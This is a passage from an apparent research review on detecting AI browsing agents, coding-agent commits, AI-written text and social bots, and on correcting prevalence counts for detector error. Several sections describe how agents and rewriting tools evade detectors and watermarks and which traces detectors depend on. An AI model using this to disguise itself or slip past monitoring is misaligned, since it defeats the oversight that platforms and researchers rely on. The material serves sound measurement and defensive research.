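Two features, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long clicks last, were enough for Choudhary and colleagues to catch every agent. Both reflect how Playwright operates a browser. It doesn't produce the stream of small movements that comes from a physical mouse, and its clicks all last almost the same time. The researchers had expected to recognise agents by a rhythm of pausing while the language model computes its next action and then acting in a burst, but none of the four features they designed to capture this rhythm was necessary.

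This signal remained even when the agents' apparent behaviour changed greatly. When the researchers replayed real human cursor paths in 524 sessions, the detector still flagged every session, because Playwright still delivered the clicks and scrolls. But the signal comes from the automation tool, so an agent that sends its input through the operating system, as some already do, may not produce it. The researchers expect such agents to evade the detector, though they did not test any.

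Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied more products in *FP-Agent*. They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum) and recorded 1,000 visits by each of seven agents. Five were commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, and two were open-source. The human data came from 56 students. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour told the seven agents and the humans apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. Browser and computer properties, such as screen size and fonts, gave a score of only 0.82, partly because three agents had the same ones.

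The researchers also turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identifies itself. If a website used these controls to count agents, the controls' sensitivity would depend almost entirely on the share of its agents that were Manus.

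The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had training examples from all seven agents on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training data and tested on it, the F1 score of the behavioural classifier fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding the browser properties kept it above 0.93. These scores can't be converted into a loss of sensitivity because they also penalise mistaking one agent for another, which would not affect a total count. But they show that a trace can depend on the task as well as the agent.

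Developers could also change many of the traces in an update. Skyvern, one of the open-source agents, inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters, 10 milliseconds apart. Another agent, Claude for Chrome, normally fills in a field without any keystrokes, but it used keystrokes when the researchers told it to type, so an operator can change this trace by rewording a request.

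*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found similar details in network traffic. Its classifier separated six agent systems, humans and conventional web crawlers with 100% accuracy, using request timing, the way each client set up its connection, request headers and behaviour on the page. Some of the useful traces were inconsistencies in the headers. For example, Browser Use sent combinations that break the rules a normal browser follows, and AutoGen gave inconsistent information about which browser it was. A developer who corrected these inconsistencies would remove the traces, perhaps without thinking about detection.

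So the near-perfect scores depend, at least in part, on artefacts of automation. None of these three studies tested its detector on later versions of the same agents, so they don't show how quickly the artefacts disappear. But Wang and colleagues did see ChatGPT Agent's browser properties change during their study, probably because OpenAI had updated the agent.

Traces that many agents share may last longer than the quirks of one product. In the FP-Agent data, every agent's pointer jumped to the place it clicked, while humans left a continuous trail. A detector that looks for these jumps might also recognise an agent that was not in the data. However, many browsing agents use the same few automation tools, and a change to one of these tools could remove the jumps from several products at once.

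### Signatures in code

Many counts of coding agents rely on signatures, marks that a tool adds to its own work, rather than on such inferences. An agent may commit under a dedicated account or add a line to the commit message naming it as a co-author. The detector is then a search rule, and its sensitivity is the share of agent commits that carry a mark the rule matches.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories with several such rules. In the October 2025 snapshot, it found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Looking up the agent's dedicated account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, because most carried the signature in the commit message instead. The commits that the lookup did flag were reliably labeled. In a manual check of 92 commits from dedicated agent accounts, every label was right.

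The 3.3% is a share of detected commits, not a true sensitivity, because nobody knows how many Claude Code commits carry no signature. The detected total also includes some errors. In that snapshot, the researchers checked 80 commits with message signatures from various agents and found that a quarter were wrong or uncertain. The lookup's share rose to 4.0% in the April 2026 snapshot, so scaling up that snapshot's lookup count with the earlier 3.3% would overstate the detected total by about a fifth.

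Different agents also leave their signatures in different places. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with AIDev, a dataset of agent-authored pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or reject).

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
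| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns cover different periods and units, but the rankings are almost reversed. The researchers attribute this to how the tools work. Codex and Cursor mostly submit pull requests, and projects often "squash" a pull request when accepting it, which combines its commits into one and can erase the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly. Within the period AIDev covers, its pull request data omitted 79% of the repositories in which the researchers found Claude Code commits. Conversely, commits revealed Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had found it.

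A count from one channel depends heavily on which agents developers use. If developers switched from Claude Code to Codex and used it just as much, a count of signed commits would fall and a count of pull requests would rise, even though total agent activity stayed the same.

Search rules also need updating when new conventions appear. In the December 2024 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude configuration files, the files that tell the agent how to work in a project. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had them. A rule list from 2024 would have found none of these projects. Only 63.6% of them also contained a commit with a Claude signature, so a search for signed commits alone would have missed the rest. Those others may have used Claude without signing or may never have used it.

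A gap in a detection rule can be mistaken for a change in the agents. The researchers' first rule for Replit, another coding tool, found four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After they added a second form of signature that Replit uses, the rule found 312,705 commits in that snapshot and 314,779 in the April 2026 snapshot. Comparing the old rule's October count with the new rule's April count would have suggested enormous growth, when the number of commits had hardly changed.

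### How a default setting changes the count

Whether an agent signs its work often depends on a setting. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its signature off. In Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases.

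A changed default affects everyone who has never touched the setting. Suppose agents make 10,000 commits every month: 8,000 for users who kept the default, 1,000 for users who chose to sign, and 1,000 for users who chose not to. If the default is to sign, 9,000 commits carry a signature and the sensitivity is 0.90. If the default is not to sign, only 1,000 do, and the sensitivity is 0.10.

In the next table, the default changes twice while a researcher keeps using a sensitivity of 0.90 to correct the count. There are no false positives.

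| Month | Default among users who keep it | Signed commits | Corrected estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | Half have updated to "do not sign" | 5,000 | 5,556 | 10,000 |
| 3 | Do not sign | 1,000 | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| 4 | Sign again | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The agents' work is identical in all four months, but the gradual fall in the estimate could pass for a real decline in use.

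Missing signatures can also distort estimates of a detector's specificity. Horikawa and colleagues cite earlier work that found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of the AIDev pull requests labelled as human. If a researcher tested the detector in the running example on such a set, correct flags on the hidden agents would count as false positives, and the measured specificity would be about 0.91 instead of 0.95.

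### Detecting commits without signatures

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a detector can find agent commits once the signatures are gone. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories and used signatures to label those by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's agent Jules. They then removed the signatures from the text, trained detectors on what was left, and tested them on repositories that were not in the training data.

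They report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every agent commit scores above every human one. AUC doesn't depend on the detection threshold or the prevalence of agent commits, so it measures how well a detector ranks commits but not what share of its flags are correct.

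The best AUC on the full test set was 0.859. Agents made 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in that set, and at the chosen threshold the detector caught 49.7% of them. Its precision was 0.332, so about two of every three flags were on commits labelled human. Some of those may have been unsigned agent commits, because the researchers labelled a commit human if they found no agent signature. If the labels are all correct, the detector wrongly flagged 6.3% of human commits.

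A count can be correct despite such low precision if the error rates are accurate. But this detector's sensitivity and false positive rate are only 43 percentage points apart, so the correction magnifies any change in them. If the false positive rate rose by one point, the estimate would rise from 5.9% to 8.1%.

Most of the signal came from commit messages. The median Claude Code message in a typical repository had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. A detector that used only the changed code reached an AUC of 0.716. The main detector's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to chance, when Claude Code and human commits were matched for repository, language, month and approximate size. The detector relied mainly on Claude Code's long messages and large changes, so a new default for message length could make it obsolete.

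### Agents absent from training, and a template that came and went

To simulate a new agent, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every repository in which it appeared. They tested one detector based on 32 measurements, such as message length and change size, and another based on word frequencies. They set the threshold using only the remaining agents.

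| Agent left out | Its commits in the test | AUC, measurements | AUC, word frequencies | Sensitivity, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.702 | 0.524 | 0.5% |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.706 | 0.630 | 25.0% |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.898 | 0.739 | 55.2% |
| Google Jules | 313 | 0.921 | 0.835 | 54.6% |
| Devin | 75 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 70.7% |

The good results for the last three agents are based on few commits and may reflect training on Claude Code, whose long messages resemble theirs. For Claude Code itself, the detector still ranked agent commits above human ones more often than not (AUC 0.702), but nearly all the agent's commits scored below the threshold, which was set too high for this agent. The detector reportedly flagged 0.5% of Claude Code commits and about 0.4% of human commits, so its flags were almost useless for estimating how common Claude Code was.

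The researchers also trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each of the following 14 months. For Claude Code, its AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but it caught at most 9.1% of the agent's commits in any month. Its precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the detector, but the rise happened because Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%.

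Training on newer data helped, but it changed both error rates. On the August 2026 commits, a detector trained on data up to July 2026 caught 18.5% of Claude Code's work, compared with 7.5% for the June 2025 detector. The reported precision figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 1.9% to 4.9%. A researcher who switched to the newer detector but kept the older one's error rates in the correction formula would have estimated Claude Code's share of commits at about 80%, when the true share was 10.8%.

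A detector's performance can also recover without retraining. The AUC of the June 2025 detector for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August. Horikawa and colleagues suggest a possible explanation in the template that Copilot's pull requests leave in commit messages when a project squashes their commits. The share of Copilot commit messages with the template's "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later recovered.

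Detectors trained on more recent commits had the same dip in the same months, so the age of the training data can't explain it, and retraining every month wouldn't have prevented it. A count corrected with fixed error rates could have shown Copilot's activity falling in the spring and recovering in the summer, even if Copilot had made the same number of commits throughout.

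## Why deliberate disguise differs from ordinary change

Copilot's template and GPT-5's vocabulary probably changed for reasons unrelated to detectors. Operators make other changes to evade detection. Under ordinary drift, a detector's sensitivity depends on which agents are present, but under evasion it also depends on the detector itself, because operators who can see its verdicts will change whatever it reacts to.

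Suppose two detectors look for different traces and each catches 90% of agents. A platform then starts banning the accounts that the first detector flags, but nobody acts on the second detector's flags. Operators have a reason to remove the traces that the first detector relies on. Its sensitivity might fall to 40% while the second detector's stays at 90%, even though both examine the same agents on the same day.

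Ordinary change can also make agents easier to detect, as GPT-5 was for Pangram. Successful evasion always lowers sensitivity, so a researcher can't expect its effects to average out over time or across operators.

### The detector moves first

Computer scientists call this situation strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game with two moves. First, a player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Then a player called Contestant, who knows the rule, may change those features at a cost. In the paper's example, a school wants to select promising pupils. The number of books in a pupil's home predicts success at school, but if the school selected on that number, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

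Contestant scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it gains from changing its features to win acceptance only if the change costs less than 2. For an AI agent, acceptance means being labelled human. In the running example, the detector catches 900 of 1,000 agents. If disguise works and is worthwhile for 600 of those 900, sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.30, and a researcher who still corrects with 0.90 will estimate a prevalence of 2.9% when the true figure is 10%. The researcher measured the 0.90 accurately, but on agents whose operators had no reason to react.

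Operators have more reason to react if a detector is widely used. Ren and colleagues note that Pangram has integrations with Substack and Gmail, so its verdicts can affect how readers treat a text. Tools for disguising AI text are also in demand. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied 19 tools that rewrite AI text, most of them sold as a way to avoid detection. When the paper was published, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store for customised chatbots were such tools.

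Keeping a detector secret helps only partly. Hardt and colleagues point out that information can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. On a social platform, the agents' operators learn of a decision each time an account is banned. A researcher who uses a private detector and publishes only totals gives operators much less to learn from, but disguises aimed at other detectors may still work against it.

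*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) observes that gaming a classifier does harm only when it gets someone accepted who should be rejected. A human who rewrites a post to avoid a false flag ends up with the correct label. Evasion by AI agents therefore lowers the detector's sensitivity, while rewriting by humans can only raise its specificity. Both changes make a fixed correction underestimate prevalence.

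Updating the detector doesn't remove the evader's advantage. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) treats the problem as a repeated game in which the classifier's owner publicly commits to a rule at each step before the next participant responds.

### Three rounds of detection and evasion

Ren and colleagues simulated such a game with scientific abstracts. The evader could see a detector's verdicts and tried to make AI text pass as human. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI rewrites but only 27% of the disguised ones, with an "AI-assisted" verdict counted as half a detection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 98% to 63.5%, which implies that specificity stayed at 100% and only sensitivity fell. If AI wrote 20% of a collection and all of that text had the same disguise, a correction that still assumed 96% sensitivity would estimate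 the AI share at 5.6%.

Ren and colleagues could not retrain Pangram, so they tested retraining on a smaller detector of their own, which labelled single sentences. Before each round, they trained it on the AI text from all earlier rounds, and the evader then looked for a disguise that would fool the retrained version. In the third and last round, the detector caught 49.2% of the disguised sentences. Its balanced accuracy of 69.3% implies that it also wrongly flagged about 11% of human sentences.

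Retraining made evasion harder, but the evader still succeeded in every round. It needed 10 attempts in the first round, which targeted Pangram, then 15 and finally 35 against the retrained detectors.

The 27% and 49.2% figures come from different detectors and different units of text, so they don't form a trend. Researchers couldn't use either figure as the sensitivity in the Rogan-Gladen formula for a real platform. The experiment measured what a persistent evader can achieve on abstracts, but not how many operators make that effort.

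### Whether any detector could succeed

When a detector misses disguised text, it may be looking for the wrong traces, or there may be no usable traces left. Ren and colleagues' results point to the first explanation, because an adaptive method kept its detection rate in the same experiment. The absence of usable traces would limit every detector, and mathematicians can express this limit with the total variation distance.

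The total variation distance between AI and human texts is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and humans produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

A detector in effect defines a set, namely all the texts that it flags. Its sensitivity is the probability that an AI text is in the set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text is. The difference between these rates therefore can't exceed the total variation distance. Since balanced accuracy is one half plus half of that difference,

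balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + total variation distance) / 2.

Suppose posts differ only in length, and 60% of agent posts are long compared with 20% of human posts. The distance is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so balanced accuracy can't exceed (1 + 0.40) / 2 = 70%. A detector that flags every long post reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80, so more training data can't raise its balanced accuracy.

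The same limit applies to counts. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the difference between the detector's two flagging rates and so can't exceed the distance. At a distance of 0.40, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the corrected estimate by at least 2.5 points. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) expresses the limit as a cap on sensitivity, which can't exceed the false positive rate plus the distance. At that distance, a detector with a 5% false positive rate could catch at most 45% of agent posts.

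*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used this kind of argument to question whether detection has a future. It derived a limit on AUC, the measure of ranking that Horikawa and colleagues used for commits:

AUC ≤ ½ + distance − distance² / 2.

It also reported that the estimated distance shrank as language models became more advanced, and argued that an evader could use better models to shrink the distance further.

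*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that the distance depends on how much text a detector sees from each source. If the two distributions differ at all, the distance approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows. In the example with long and short posts, a detector that sees ten independent posts per account does best by flagging accounts with at least four long ones. It then catches 94.5% of agents and leaves 87.9% of humans unflagged, so the limit on balanced accuracy rises from 70% to 91%. This helps researchers who count accounts, but only if the accounts post enough and each account's posts come from one source. An operator who spreads the same output over many accounts leaves less evidence on each.

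One successful detector is enough to show that the distance between AI and human texts is large, but one failure doesn't show that other detectors would fail. In an extreme case of failure, Masrour and colleagues tested Google's SynthID watermark, a statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's text so that a matching detector can find it. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 87.6% of watermarked texts before a tool rewrote them and 5.4% afterwards. It then flagged AI and human texts at almost the same rate, so its flags were useless for counting AI texts, but a detector that looks for other traces might still work.

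Other evidence also suggests that disguised text usually keeps some traces. Ren and colleagues could separate human and AI text almost perfectly, even in single sentences, whenever the training data matched the test data. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), a disguise that considerably weakened many automatic detectors did not fool the expert human readers as a group.

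In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), heavy rewriting moved AI texts' scores towards the detectors' threshold, but not clearly into the range of human scores. On one of the two datasets, every detector still had an AUC of at least 0.857 after this rewriting, which requires a distance of at least 0.47 between the AI and human distributions. A fixed threshold can therefore miss many AI texts that the detector still ranks above most human writing. Lighter rewriting made the texts easier to detect.

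These results cover the models and disguises the researchers tried. Ren and colleagues leave open whether human and AI writing will eventually become too similar for any method to tell them apart.

### Agents that never enter the validation sample

Even if a detector could catch disguised agents, researchers may be unable to measure how many it misses. Validation samples include only agents that disclosed themselves or that someone identified. The accounts in fox8, for example, revealed themselves by accident. An agent whose disguise works is never labelled, so sensitivity measured on labelled agents tends to be higher than the detector's sensitivity to unlabelled ones.

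Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents are open or clumsy and the detector flags 95% of them, while the other 400 are disguised and it flags 25%. Its true sensitivity is 0.67. Suppose also that researchers have identified 360 agents from the first group and only 20 from the second. If these are typical of their groups, the measured sensitivity is 0.91.

The bias is larger for harmful agents if they are more likely than other agents to be disguised. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents run scams and 80 of those are disguised. The next table shows the number of flagged agents divided by the measured sensitivity, assuming no false positives.

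| Purpose | True number | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 39 | 43 |
| Other | 900 | 631 | 691 |
| All agents | 1,000 | 670 | 734 |

The correction misses 57% of the scam agents but only 23% of the others, so scams also appear to be a smaller share of agent activity than they are. However, disguise does not prove harmful aims. Masrour and colleagues report that sellers advertise their rewriting tools mainly to students, and some to marketers who want to rank higher in search results.

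The source of the labels can make the problem worse. If researchers take their known agents from accounts a platform banned, and the platform used the detector under study to choose them, they will measure a sensitivity of 100% whatever the true value is. Cresci and colleagues describe a related error, in which a detector uses a feature that researchers also used to select and label the accounts. In their example, simple detectors relied on whether Twitter had verified an account, which was one of the labelling criteria.

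Researchers can create disguised agents themselves and measure how many a detector catches. This gives a sensitivity for each disguise they try, but not the share of real agents that use it. If nobody knows that share, the figures above show only that overall sensitivity lies between 0.25 and 0.95.

### Evidence that detectors can withstand disguise

Independent tests have found much lower error rates than the repeated game did. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four language models. They then ran the AI passages through one commercial rewriting tool. Depending on the genre and the model, Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai 2% to 21% and GPTZero 26% to 77%. For fiction by Claude Opus 4, rewriting raised GPTZero's miss rate from 3% to 77%,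 while Pangram missed none before or after.

This shows that a good detector can work against a disguise that defeats another detector. But Jabarian and Imas used the tool's standard setting, and no one adjusted the text in response to Pangram's verdicts. They expect their results to change in what they call an arms race, and they recommend routine audits.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the language models were given simple instructions, each detector missed at most 1% of 297 AI passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the miss rates rose to 10% for Pangram, 11% for GPTZero and 18% for Originality.ai. Here too, some miss rates were far from the average. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Epoch AI tested only this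 kind of disguise and, again, did not let an evader respond to the verdicts.

Training a detector on some kinds of disguised text may also help it detect other kinds. Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram's developer, compared versions of a detector trained with and without a small amount of disguised text. At the default threshold, the additional training raised detection of disguised essays from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.27% to 3.4%. When they set both versions to a 5% false positive rate, detection rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from flagging more text overall.

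The researchers say that the detector also recognises tools absent from its training data, but they didn't publish separate results for familiar and unfamiliar tools. In a more direct test, limited to a single round, they built a disguise to evade their own detector, which still caught 93.2% of the texts at its default threshold. Ren and colleagues cite this work and report that detectors trained on disguised text were harder to evade, but that evasion remained possible.

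Defending against disguise can thus lower specificity, even though disguise itself does not. A researcher who switched to the more robust version but still corrected with the old false positive rate would estimate that AI wrote about 3% of a collection that contained no AI text. Pangram says it has internal models that catch nearly all disguised text, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

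### What disguise costs the operator

In strategic classification, whether someone evades a detector depends on what they would give up by doing so. Hardt and colleagues mention spam that contains a link to malicious software. The spammer could avoid detection by removing the link, but that would defeat the message's purpose. Detectors that rely on features evaders can't easily give up should keep their sensitivity longer. In experiments with review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to account for what spammers would give up by evading it outperformed a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumptions about what they would give up were only roughly right.

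One drawback of disguising text is lower quality. Masrour and colleagues asked a language model whether an original passage or its rewritten version was more fluent. It preferred the rewritten version 26% of the time for the best group of rewriting tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. The test used only 25 samples per tool. An operator who just needs to fill many accounts with passable posts may not care about fluency. Disguised text can also still be useful, since the disguised abstracts in Ren and colleagues' experiment generally kept the information in the originals.

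Operators can also use a disguise without having to find it themselves. The evader in the repeated game needed more attempts in each round, but a company that sells a rewriting tool pays for that search once and can spread the expense over all its customers. Many operators could then adopt the same disguise quickly, reducing a detector's sensitivity to all their agents at once.

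## How human behaviour and the choice of platform change false alarms

Specificity can change even if the agents stay the same, because people change how they write and different platforms attract different people. When agents are rare, even a small fall in specificity can badly distort a count.

### A decade of human writing

To test whether a detector now flags more human text than it used to, a researcher needs recent text that people certainly wrote, which has been hard to find since ChatGPT came into wide use. Ren and colleagues therefore used older text and imagined that language models had spread after 2010, so that developers could only trust human text from 2010 or earlier. They trained a detector on sentences from 2010 arXiv abstracts and on AI rewrites, then tested it on abstracts from each year up to 2020. They knew that people had written the originals because the real language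 models came later.

The detector recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so its false positive rate rose from 14.1% to 26.6%. If it caught 90% of AI sentences, a correction using the 2010 false positive rate would attribute to AI about 16% of a 2020 collection written entirely by humans.

Ren and colleagues also tested a widely used method by Liang and colleagues, which uses word patterns to estimate the AI share of a whole collection without classifying individual texts. When given only human-written sentences, it estimated that AI had written 2.3% of those from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020. A study using this method could therefore have reported a rise in AI writing during a decade when there was almost none.

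In the simulation, 2010 stands in for 2022, the last year from which researchers can collect human text with some confidence. The simulation covers ten years, but only four have passed since 2022. At the same average pace, this detector's specificity would have fallen by about five percentage points by now, instead of 12.5. The pace may be different today, because people were not reading chatbot prose every day between 2010 and 2020. Ren and colleagues expect such reading to influence how people write, which could make human text look more like AI text and increase false positives faster than the simulation suggests.

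The simulation also used single sentences and a small detector. A commercial detector that analyses whole texts and has far more training data may perform better. To look for signs of this, Ren and colleagues trained their detectors on text from 2020 and estimated AI use in abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary detectors showed an increase more than three times as large as an adaptive method did, which also learns from unlabelled text from the year being studied. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive method's, which they take as a sign that a large, professionally trained detector can so far counter the drift.

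This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true share for 2025. A detector can give a low estimate because it avoids false positives or because it misses AI text. Ren and colleagues report that the adaptive method, as configured for this test, is worse at detecting AI text, so its agreement with Pangram does not show how many false positives either detector produces.

### The shortage of text known to be human

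Most published false positive rates come from text written before 2022. Pangram, for example, had one false positive among 5,000 PNAS abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Old text is a safe source of human examples, but people may now write differently. If so, the corrected estimate of AI-written text may be too high.

Using recent text creates the opposite problem. Some of the supposedly human texts may be AI-written, and correct flags on them then count as false alarms, as they do with unsigned agent commits. This lowers the measured specificity and makes the estimate of AI text too low.

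Paying people to write new texts avoids both problems in principle, and Ren and colleagues, who discussed the matter with prominent detection companies, know of no other solution. But paid writing is expensive, and someone has to make sure that the writers don't use AI. Ren and colleagues also point out that paid writing differs from human writing in general, so a specificity measured on paid essays may not hold for hurried forum posts.

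Labels on accounts can also go out of date. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) describes a new version of Botometer, which scored 332 accounts as bots although the training data labelled them human and the old version scored them as human. The researchers inspected 50 of these by hand and found that the label was no longer accurate for most. Some had been inactive for years, and others now spread spam or posted through third-party applications. The 332 accounts are only about 1% of those labelled human, but reusing their old labels would lower the measured specificity in the same way.

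### One detector, many kinds of people

Researchers studied false positives on social media for years before language models became common. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, collected results for groups of accounts that they regarded as certainly human. In May 2019, Botometer labelled these shares of them as bots:

| Group | Labelled as bots |
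|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | 12% |
| Female directors | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% |

Thirteen months earlier, Botometer had mislabelled 47% of the members of Congress. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had since added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the 0.4% is weak evidence of how often Botometer mislabels people whose accounts it has never seen.

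Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, object that social media teams typically manage public figures' accounts, so these accounts don't represent ordinary users. Their objection is a good reason not to treat any of the percentages as Botometer's general false positive rate. It also supports the view that specificity depends on the people tested, which matters for research on political debate because the data will include many public figures.

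Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study of the Twitter followers of German political parties. The original study labelled 9.9% of followers as bots during the 2017 election campaign, but the same threshold labelled 51.8% as bots in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil saw no evidence that the followers had changed fundamentally, and they found no social bots among the 109 flagged accounts they inspected. Cresci and colleagues criticise them for changing their labelling criteria during the study and for counting accounts that cross-post through apps as human, so the exact number of false positives is in dispute. Still, the fivefold rise in 20 months could reflect a change in the detector as easily as a change in the followers, and keeping the threshold constant does not show which changed.

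### Botometer in two languages over three months

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer more systematically. They used five sets of accounts: 516 German politicians, 502 US politicians, 928 mostly English-language bots, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 bots and humans that Botometer's developers had labelled. Most of the bots described themselves as bots. A script requested scores for all 4,134 accounts every day from March to early June 2019.

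Two of their comparisons used the same 928 bots with different humans. Botometer separated the bots from US politicians with an AUC of 0.93, but from German politicians with an AUC of only 0.77. Since the bots were the same, the difference must come from the human accounts. Language may be the reason, or Botometer may have had the members of Congress in its training data, as Gallwitz and Kreil suspect. Either way, the US result would have been a poor predictor of Botometer's performance on German politicians.

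Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then calculated the detector's errors in a population with 15% bots, using the threshold of 0.76 from the study of German parties. With all their data combined, 41% of the flagged accounts would belong to humans, and the detector would miss about 80% of the bots. With only the German politicians and the 928 bots, 76% of the flagged accounts would belong to humans, and the detector would miss about 90% of the bots.

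These figures imply that Botometer flagged about 10% of the bots and between 5% and 6% of the German politicians. Because these rates are so close, the Rogan-Gladen formula would magnify an error in the share of accounts flagged about twentyfold. The detector would therefore not be useful for counting bots even if its error rates were known correctly.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 7.4% of German politicians and 0.6% of US politicians had scores both above and below the threshold, as did 27.2% of the 928 bots. A researcher who labels an account as a bot if its score ever exceeds the threshold will therefore flag more humans than one who uses a single day's scores, and the difference will be larger in Germany than in the United States.

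Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one who might have done so, because she had set Facebook to copy her posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly posted during the period. A detector that mistakes inactivity for automation could produce many false positives on the many platforms where inactive users are common.

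### What high benchmark accuracy measured

Developers had reported near-perfect accuracy for many bot detectors, but these detectors did much worse elsewhere. To find out why, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the data behind those scores in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They trained simple decision trees that use at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. On seven of the ten datasets with a published result, these trees came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy.

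On one popular dataset, a rule that labelled an account human if it had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise, was 98% accurate. The rule worked because the dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned an earthquake. It would label nearly everyone else as a bot.

Other datasets use different criteria for labelling accounts as human. One contains verified celebrities, another people who followed a particular account and solved a CAPTCHA, and a third accounts that had not posted a known malicious link. Detectors trained on such data can learn to recognise celebrities or earthquake witnesses instead of humans in general.

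Hays and colleagues left out each of the ten datasets in turn, trained a more flexible model on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. Balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.62 for seven datasets, where guessing gives 0.50. It was 0.77 or higher for the other three, and Hays and colleagues attribute these higher scores to shared data or similar collection methods.

For some datasets, the specificity can also be calculated from the published scores and account counts. When the researchers left out the dataset of accounts that had posted no malicious links, the model labelled about 75% of that dataset's 10,000 humans as bots. When they left out the earthquake dataset, it mislabelled about one human in seven. A specificity measured on one of these groups would be useless for the other.

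Cresci and colleagues agree that supervised detectors often fail on new data, but they call it unfair to compare a general detector with a tree fitted to the dataset it is tested on, because the general detector has a harder task. They add that Hays and colleagues tested only a narrow set of supervised methods and ignored detectors that compare groups of accounts. They also consider an unbiased, complete dataset of bots impossible, because operators hide their bots. These objections limit what the study shows about bot detection as a whole, but they don't make the false positive rates in the datasets reliable. Celebrities and earthquake witnesses stand out because of how researchers chose them, which has nothing to do with operators hiding bots.

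### Whether humans vary less than bots

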